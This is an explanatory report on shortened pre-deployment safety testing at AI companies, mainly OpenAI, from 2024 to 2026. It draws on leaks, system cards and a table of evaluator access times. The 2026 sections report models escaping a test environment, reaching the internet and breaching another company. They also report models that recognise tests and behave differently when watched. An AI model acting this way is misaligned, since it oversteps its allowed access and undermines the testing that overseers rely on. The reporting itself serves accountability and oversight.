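# Reports of Shortened Safety Testing Before AI Model Releases, 2024 to 2026

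## What safety testing before release involves and what companies promised

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train AI models on very large amounts of data, then adjust the models' behaviour with further training. Before releasing a new model to the public, the company runs safety tests on it, usually called pre-deployment testing. This practice developed under voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces, and the first laws came later.

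Since 2024, employees, outside testers and journalists have reported that leading companies cut the time for safety tests, published the results after release, or ended testing to meet a launch date. Whether a report shows a broken promise depends on what the tests involve and what the company had promised, and the promises are looser than a reader might expect.

In this report, release means the first day the public can use a model, even if the company labels that version a "preview" or "experimental". The testing window is the number of days from when testers first get access to the model, or a near-final version of it, until release. Companies publish their test results in a safety report, which they call a system card or model card. The publication lag is the number of days between release and the publication of the safety report.

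### From the end of training to release

Testing usually begins with automated evaluations, in which a program gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. These tests take little effort to rerun, so companies use them to decide which models need deeper assessment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, collects the relevant passages of company policy. Microsoft runs a first round of indicator tests during training, after training and again before deployment, and only a model with frontier capabilities (roughly, those of the most advanced models) goes on to a deeper assessment. Similarly, Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR quotes, required no further testing for a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A short testing period for a minor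 update may therefore be consistent with a company's policy.

In red teaming, people attack a model to find its failures, for instance by trying to talk it out of a refusal. OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks this way. They worked partly on earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and OpenAI used the weaknesses they found to build new tests for later checkpoints.

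Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some are question sets that biologists help write. Others are trials with human participants, such as uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model's help than without it. METR notes that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

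Companies may also bring in outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, to test a model. These evaluators need access before release partly because the public version is harder to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that safeguards on the public version can hide what the model can do, and that query limits can leave testers with too few runs for a statistically sound result. Even before release, outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can put questions to the model and read its answers but cannot look inside it.

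The results then go to an internal safety body, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's recommendations range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the decision. A board committee, formed in May 2024 according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), oversees major releases. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist, and at Naver, the board or its risk committee decides.

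### Why testing takes calendar time

The least predictable part of testing is elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do so that a test does not understate its abilities. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, had no suitable tool, or received a poor prompt, and a determined attacker would get around all of those obstacles. Evaluators therefore try other prompts, write software that lets the model use tools and work in steps, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later do. Because elicitation has no natural end, testers may stop when they meet a standard of confidence they set beforehand or when they reach a deadline.

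Trials with people are slow because testers must recruit participants, give them time to work and grade what they produce. Extra computers do little to speed this up.

Tests also break when a tool crashes or a task turns out to be impossible, and the resulting low score looks like a weak model's until somebody investigates. Charnock and colleagues write that with about one to three weeks of access, outside evaluators can find obvious vulnerabilities but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. The main danger is a false negative, where testers miss a dangerous ability. More time also helps prevent false positives, because testers can recheck an alarming result before they report it.

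If the tests find a problem, the developer has to fix it, through further training or added filters, and then test the fix. Amazon's policy explicitly includes a second evaluation after the company applies safeguards. Each fix, like any other training during the testing window, produces a somewhat different model. Testers must then repeat their work on the new checkpoint or argue that the old results still hold.

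Charnock and colleagues favour giving evaluators more time, and use the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as their benchmark. They concede that a model may change so much in that time that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model early, but then it has a finished product that it is not selling. Longer testing also takes up more of the developer's staff time. The calculation also assumes that the number of testers stays the same, but a company that halves the window might double the team. Doubling the team would help with writing new tests, but much less with a human trial.

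### The White House commitments

The first widely shared promises date from July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to commitments that the White House had negotiated. The official fact sheet, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), includes a promise that company staff and outsiders would both test the security of AI systems before release. In the full list, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies promise red teaming, with independent experts taking part, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promise to give significant attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to a model's ability to copy itself. For every significant new release in scope, they promise a public report covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial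 testing.

The list contains no minimum testing time and no deadline for the report. On a literal reading, a company that published its report two months after release would have kept its promise, but the report would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model at launch.

The July text is also narrow in scope, covering only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of models a new one must surpass. The meaning of "current" is unclear. If it means July 2023, the text covers nearly every flagship model since then, but if it means the day of each release, it doesn't cover a model that only matches a rival's. For later signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published that September, instead compares a new model with the signing company's own most advanced model. Fifteen companies had signed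 by the end of 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported another gap in the commitments, which did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023).

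### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit on AI safety in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government published its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024 and updated it on 7 February 2025 to add signatories, which explains why some press reports give a February date. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

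The Seoul signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". They also promise to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also sets no minimum testing time. The closest it comes is a promise to assign "sufficient resources" to the work.

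The companies reaffirm that they will publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, and they promise to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company with no outside testing could comply by saying so. The only firm deadline is for a separate safety framework, which each company was to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

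OpenAI went further on the same day, writing in its statement for the summit that as it moved towards its next frontier model it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". This is the only promise here about the length of testing, and OpenAI did not say how much time it would add.

There was already some reason to doubt that such voluntary promises would hold. At the previous summit, in Bletchley Park, England, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the British government's institute that access.

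### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 it counted twelve companies with such a policy. It found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a deployment.

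METR also found rules on when to run evaluations in nine policies, and these rules come closest to a testing schedule. Amazon tests during training and before deployment, Naver aims to test every quarter, and Anthropic, in the version METR quotes, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a measure of training effort or after six months of accumulated improvements. None of the passages METR quotes on timing sets a minimum number of days between the start of testing and release.

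The policies on publication vary more. Amazon promises to publish information about its evaluations "in connection with the launch" of a frontier model, and Anthropic promises to release summaries when it deploys one, so a long delay would be hard to reconcile with either promise. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, with possible redactions, but the passage METR quotes gives no date for publication. OpenAI promises independent evaluation only when it deems that a launch warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

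Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do. They also criticize the use of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in describing important decisions, because these make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Companies also revise these documents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026.

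A company could therefore test a new flagship model for a few days and still argue that it had kept to the White House list, the Seoul commitments and the timing rules of its own framework. OpenAI would find it harder to reconcile such brief testing with its promise of additional time.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Press coverage often conflates three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a company shortened the testing window, that it published the safety report late, and that it put a launch date ahead of a test result or a tester's objection.

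Showing that a company shortened its testing window requires the date testers first got the model, the release date, and a baseline, such as the testing time for the company's previous models or its original plan for this one. Release dates are public, but companies usually do not publish access dates, so that evidence has to come from testers, staff or internal documents. Even a well-documented short interval may not mean the model was tested too little, because the company may have tested earlier checkpoints for months, or the model may be a small update that needed less testing.

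A late safety report is much easier to establish, since the release dates of the model and the report are both public, but it is weak evidence about the testing itself. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Both statements may well have been true, but until a report appears, outsiders have only the company's word that the tests took place and cannot judge whether they were any good.

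The claim that a launch date overrode a test result or an objection is the most serious and the hardest to prove. Proving it requires a record, from before release, of a failed test or of a tester asking for more time. It also requires evidence that the people who decided knew of this and went ahead because of the date, not because they thought the tester was mistaken or believed a late repair had solved the problem. Minutes and messages from the time are the best evidence, followed by the accounts of several people who were present. Even complete proof might not show that the company broke its own policy. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the chief executive or somebody he designates makes the final decision on deployment after hearing the safety group's advice, and may accept whatever risk remains.

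## What staff and testers told reporters

Much of the evidence about shortened testing windows comes from people who spoke to newspapers, usually anonymously. The most detailed case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. Three people complained to a reporter about how the company had tested it, and a member of OpenAI's testing team then confirmed their main point.

### The GPT-4o launch

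GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework to a new model. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people whom the Post described as familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. They asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The Post cited no internal documents.

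According to the report, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before the safety tests had begun. One critic complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe. The invitation suggests that leaders had settled on a launch before they had the results, though many employees expected the model to pass and the company could have cancelled the party.

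A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team also spoke to the Post anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said that this was enough time to complete them, though he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He said that when he realised in April that time would be short, he talked to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

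A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start work as soon as the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour. With a spare model ready, the company could act on a bad result without missing its launch date, so the tests could still have changed what it released. But the plan only worked if the testers recognised a problem within the week, and the advisory group had little time to catch anything they missed.

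OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, a commitment similar to one in its statement for the Seoul summit, eight days after the launch. The preparedness representative said the team was rethinking its whole approach. Both sides agree that the evaluations took a week and that this was tight, but they disagree about whether it was enough.

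That week was also only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company ran its framework evaluations throughout training and did a "final sweep" before launch. More than 100 outside red teamers had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June. The one-week figure seems to refer to testing of the near-final model. That testing matters most for the release decision, but OpenAI had also learned about GPT-4o from earlier tests.

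Held also pointed out that OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The system card supports her account. The version that OpenAI released in May produced only text, and red teamers kept testing the voice features for more than a month afterwards. OpenAI therefore delayed the features that raised the newest risks, such as imitating a user's voice, but did not delay the text version. METR and Apollo Research, the two outside evaluators whose results appear in the card, did their assessments after the text version was public.

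### Nine days and a disputed persuasion score

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal published a second account of the same launch. According to a summary by the technology news site Beebom, researchers had nine days for the safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. In a report for Fortune, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with their own sources, who were current and former employees and other people who knew the company's operations. All the sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements.

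The Post's one week and the Journal's nine days may be the same period counted differently. Neither the Post nor Fortune gave the date the tests began, and the difference is too small to matter much.

Fortune explains more fully than the Post why the window was so short. OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, and it scheduled its own event for the day before to draw attention away from them. One source told Fortune that safety teams "pleaded" with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches when they asked, but this time she said the date could not move. Testing was not entirely finished or verified by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary assessment was that the model was safe to release.

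This account comes closer than the others about GPT-4o to showing that a launch date overrode an objection, but it does not prove that one did. Only one anonymous source reported the request and the refusal, and the safety teams wanted time to finish their work, a milder objection than a warning that the model was dangerous. OpenAI denied the account and said that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That statement is hard to reconcile with the preparedness representative's description, in which the launch date came first and the team arranged its tests to fit.

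The same source told Fortune that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's opinions or get them to do something. The source said the researcher told colleagues that the risk might be "high", although the company had rated it "medium". Under its framework at the time, OpenAI would not deploy a model rated high until it had brought the rating down to medium.

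OpenAI measured GPT-4o's persuasiveness by having participants read articles it had written or chat with it, then recording how their opinions on selected political topics changed. OpenAI compared the results with those for articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. The text version "marginally crossed into medium risk" on thresholds that OpenAI had set in advance, and the voice version was low risk.

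OpenAI told Fortune that the higher ratings resulted from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's risk. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it without the data from those tests. OpenAI did acknowledge the higher ratings, so even on its account, a question about whether GPT-4o exceeded a deployment limit came up after the model's release. A few more days before release might have allowed staff to find the flaw first. OpenAI added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. This is not very reassuring about persuasion in particular, because someone whose opinion a chatbot has shifted is unlikely to report it as an accident.

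### Leike, Saunders and the o1 launch

Two former employees criticized OpenAI under their own names, which makes their statements easier to assess, but neither statement is direct evidence about GPT-4o's tests. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Decoder, he also complained that his team had to fight for computing resources. William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out, so he was describing a pattern from earlier work.

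Kahn and colleagues reported a similar dispute over o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview form on 12 September 2024. According to a source, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to release it quickly to impress potential investors. Some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough, and many of the teams under Murati did not think it was ready, but their objections were overruled. The post-training team, which makes a model's answers more helpful and safer, normally finishes its work before release, but it was still refining o1 afterward.

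It's unclear how much of this dispute was about safety, because "not ready" can also describe an unreliable product and the report doesn't give the length of o1's testing window. OpenAI replied with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the board's safety committee. They said that the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. Both were well placed to know, but they were defending a release that their own committee was responsible for overseeing.

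### The Financial Times report on o3

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Criddle relied on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that competition had made the tests less thorough. The article cites no internal documents. Goldbach (2025) transcribed it on his blog in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

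OpenAI hoped to release o3, its next reasoning model, as early as the following week. Some testers had less than a week for their safety checks. One person testing o3 called the approach "reckless" and argued that the company was testing less just as its models became easier to use as weapons.

The claim lost some precision as other outlets repeated it. In *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, a short item for the news site Semafor, Chivers (2025) wrote that OpenAI used to allow months and "now gives just days". The original report says that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate the latest models, and that some of o3's testers had less than a week. An outside tester may not know what the company's staff did before the tester's own access began. METR, which also tested o3, published its own remarks on the model.

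OpenAI agreed with its critics that testing had become shorter, but not that it had become worse. The company said it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Automation may reasonably explain some of the reduction. A question set that took weeks to write for one model can run on the next within hours, and OpenAI had far more such tests in 2025 than in 2022. Automation explains less well why OpenAI would spend less time on trials with human participants or on the search for abilities that nobody has written a test for. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to show which tests it ran on each model and how long each took.

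#### Fine-tuned versions

Criddle also reported a problem largely unrelated to the number of days, concerning OpenAI's commitment to test customised versions of its models for potential misuse. Staff build these versions by fine-tuning, which means collecting specialised material, on virology for example, and training the model further on it. This is a demanding form of elicitation because it shows roughly what a determined group with expertise could get from the model. It is also expensive, because it requires outside experts, new data sets, engineers and computing power.

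According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done only limited testing of fine-tuned models, using an older and less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that o3-mini's safety report mentions that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve one biological task but gives no such result for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the public deserved to know if the company was not following through on its commitment. He warned that AI companies might be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

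This fits with OpenAI's description of its earlier work. For GPT-4o, OpenAI trained a research-only version that would answer dangerous biological questions without refusing, and compared how well experts and novices did with that version, with the ordinary model and with only the internet. So the company had already run a test of this kind a year earlier. It told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that its methods were the best it could do. Most testing in this field lacks an agreed recipe, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI would report such results for one model and omit them for its more capable successors. Cost and lack of time are both plausible reasons.

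#### Checkpoints

A former OpenAI technical staff member told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI sometimes ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints and then updated the model before release. Its safety reports refer to "near-final" versions. The company replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

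OpenAI thus acknowledged that the two versions were not exactly the same. Whether the difference matters depends on what the last round of training changed. A small change to the tone of the model's answers would probably not affect its biology score, but training it to use software tools better could unintentionally make it better at hacking. To check, a developer can rerun its automated tests on the final version at little expense and publish both sets of scores. Outsiders who see only the earlier scores have to trust the company's description of the changes.

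### Whether GPT-4 is a fair baseline

The Financial Times reported that testers had a few days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's own documents from that time make it less clear that standards fell as sharply as these figures suggest.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that the model finished training in August 2022 and that staff had been testing and improving it ever since. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts that August. Its launch announcement described six months spent "iteratively aligning" GPT-4 using lessons from adversarial testing and ChatGPT, so for much of this period the company was also finishing the product. People who speak of six months of testing are counting both kinds of work.

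The outside experts worked part-time. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI’s red team* in the Financial Times and reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. OpenAI had hired about 50, so together they worked roughly 500 to 2,000 hours. A hypothetical team of twelve working 20-hour days for nine days, the pace that sources described for GPT-4o, would work 2,160 hours. The comparison is rough, because the GPT-4 figure leaves out OpenAI's own staff and people can't work carefully for 20 hours a day, but it shows that the length of a testing period is a poor measure of the effort put into it.

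GPT-4 also did not meet the standards that critics later applied to o3. According to OpenAI, the outside experts had access to early versions and precursors of the launch model. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before its release, after testing several similar versions. The system card also explicitly leaves custom fine-tuning out of scope. However, OpenAI had not yet adopted its Preparedness Framework, so leaving out fine-tuning did not break a promise under that framework.

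OpenAI also reportedly did not always respect its safety reviews in this period. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. If this account is accurate, the testing window was long, but the board was not told what the committee had decided.

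The long window had benefits that a short one would struggle to match. Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the red team, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and to find a place that could make it. OpenAI had time to train the model against such requests before release. Murgia also reports that Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, and other security testers saw the model's answers become considerably safer during their work. They were seeing repeated rounds of finding a problem, fixing it and testing again. Extra staff can run more tests at once, but each round can start only after the previous one ends.

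One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times in 2025 that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the best argument for treating GPT-4's testing period as a standard, since a team that stopped after a week would presumably have missed them. But the account is one anonymous person's recollection and doesn't identify the capabilities. If the testers who found them worked a few hours a week, two months may amount to only several days of full-time work.

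GPT-4 was also unusually new, so its testers had to work out what to look for, while o3's testers could reuse tests and experience from several earlier models. But o3 was much more capable, so an ability that testers missed could do more damage. I can't see a way to tell from these differences how many days of testing would be fair.

GPT-4o is a closer comparison to o3 because OpenAI tested both under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised more time for testing after the GPT-4o launch, but eleven months later some of o3's testers had less than a week. This gives reason to doubt that everyone who tested o3 got the promised extra time. It doesn't prove that the testing window shrank again, because the figures for the two models may cover different groups of testers.

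### Warnings about monitoring in 2026

A New York Times report of 29 September 2026 concerns how OpenAI ran its tests rather than how long they lasted, the subject of the earlier accounts. The Straits Times carried it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and other papers, including the Indian daily DT Next, also ran it. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would ship on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

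The evidence here is better than in the earlier cases because the reporters saw messages from the time. The article is less clear about whether the reporters read the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. If the answer is in writing, it is the most direct evidence in any of these accounts that a release schedule took priority over a safety objection.

In July 2026, months after the warnings, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that one model was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased system. The incident showed that testing can itself be dangerous, because a model under test may have strong hacking abilities and few of the public version's safeguards.

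The Times reported both the warnings and the incident, but it did not show that the missing monitoring caused the breach. Showing that would require knowing whether the emails concerned the same test environment, what monitoring the employees wanted, and whether it would have alerted someone in time to intervene.

Some details in the article make a connection plausible. A later review at OpenAI found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected, as one would expect from weak monitoring. Other details weaken the case, because Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed escapes from their own test environments, and OpenAI's newer safeguards also failed to keep a model off the internet. Better monitoring might have shortened the July incident without preventing it.

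Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged a "need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. In the article, he does not deny that the employees sent the emails or that executives answered as described. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which could affect its coverage but not the content of the messages.

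### Accounts from other companies

In November 2026, Axios published a report based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises the report and mentions no internal documents. According to the summary, researchers at both companies feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely and accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety.

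Much of this is a complaint about the pace of AI development. Some of the researchers wanted to pause the training of new models, which a person could want even if testers had all the time they asked for. The claim about testing is that models increasingly recognise when they are being watched and behave differently as a result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had said this publicly in September.

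If he is right, extra testing time would help only if testers used it to build more realistic tests or to examine the model in other ways, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would keep passing the tests it recognizes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict. He promised that the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough in its models' safety, and would not yield to commercial or political pressure. The summary gives no example of Anthropic shortening testing before a launch.

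Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023 that a company can't build the perfect product in a lab and has to "test it with people". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites this as an example of testing "in the wild". Public use reveals faults that a lab misses, as some of GPT-4's red teamers also argued, but it's a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

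These accounts include few complaints about testing time from staff at Google, Meta or xAI. Google's and Meta's disclosures of escaped models concern the security of their tests and don't specify how long either company tests a model before release.

### Why leaks cannot give a rate

These reports depend on someone talking to a reporter, so they don't establish that OpenAI rushes its tests more often than its rivals do. Suppose two companies each rush three launches out of ten. If somebody talks to a reporter every time at one company and nobody ever does at the other, newspapers will report three rushed launches at the first and none at the second.

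OpenAI has had an unusually large number of people who might talk to reporters. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left. Former employees no longer risk their jobs by speaking, though nondisclosure agreements may still deter them. In June 2024 several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so they could warn regulators and the public. OpenAI is also the best-known company in the industry, which gives reporters more reason to pursue stories about it.

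Some current employees told Kahn and colleagues that they hoped for less conflict now that coworkers they considered too worried about safety were leaving. If complaints about testing later became rarer, that might be because the tests had improved or because the people most likely to complain had left.

The source counts can't be added together across articles. The Post cited three critics, the Financial Times eight sources and Fortune an unspecified number, but the same person may have spoken to more than one publication, and readers can't tell because the sources are anonymous. People who are content with a launch also have little reason to call a reporter, and testers having enough time is not very newsworthy.

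These accounts are better evidence that testing was shortened than of how often it was. They are most reliable where the company confirmed the facts, as OpenAI did with the single week of testing for GPT-4o and the shorter testing times in 2025. Calculating how often testing was shortened would require the dates when testers first got access and when the model was released for every major launch, including those that drew no complaints.

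## How much time outside evaluators were given

Outside evaluators and companies have published some access dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the durations made public up to spring 2026. Miclchen did the research with an AI model, spot-checked the results and tells readers to verify them against the original sources, so the rows below that rely only on this collection are less certain than the others.

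The published figures don't all measure the same thing. In its safety report for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR said three weeks, as quoted by miclchen. Both may be right, since fifteen working days make three weeks. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch report, METR also said it tested the models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gives the date the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got access, but not the date it finished. Charnock and colleagues describe AISI's testing window as a week in one place and less than a week in another.

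METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, includes a dated log. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) describes its access in detail but does not state how many days it had. The list of evaluations on METR's page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also gives no durations.

The other evaluators in the table are CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit). A dash means the cited source does not give the detail.

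| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release | Version tested | Stated limitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week for most of the work | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Earlier checkpoints | Short time, simple software | OpenAI, miclchen, Briefly |
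| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of work | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | Early snapshot | Preliminary findings | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Early snapshot | Preliminary findings | Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Early checkpoint, then final | Possible bug, tests to be rerun | METR |
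| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before release, less time for testing | Two checkpoints | No formal assessment | miclchen |
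| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two earlier checkpoints | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | – | Final checkpoint | No robust measurement | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | – | – | – | METR |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six or seven days to about three weeks for o3 and up to four weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR regarded as an incremental improvement. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from a week at most to eight days, then to three working days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after its predecessor, which may explain part of the drop, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

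TechTwisted's press account, *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, reported that METR's tests of o3 were notably shorter than its tests of o1, which seems to contradict the growth in METR's testing time. However, METR dates its o1 report to 31 January 2025, weeks after the full version of o1 came out, so the o1 testing period may include work done after release.

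The table lists two evaluations without a duration, METR's evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It leaves out others with no published duration, such as the tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the American and British institutes ran in October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions only "a limited period" of access. The table also leaves out assessments done without early access, such as METR's and Apollo's assessments of GPT-4o.

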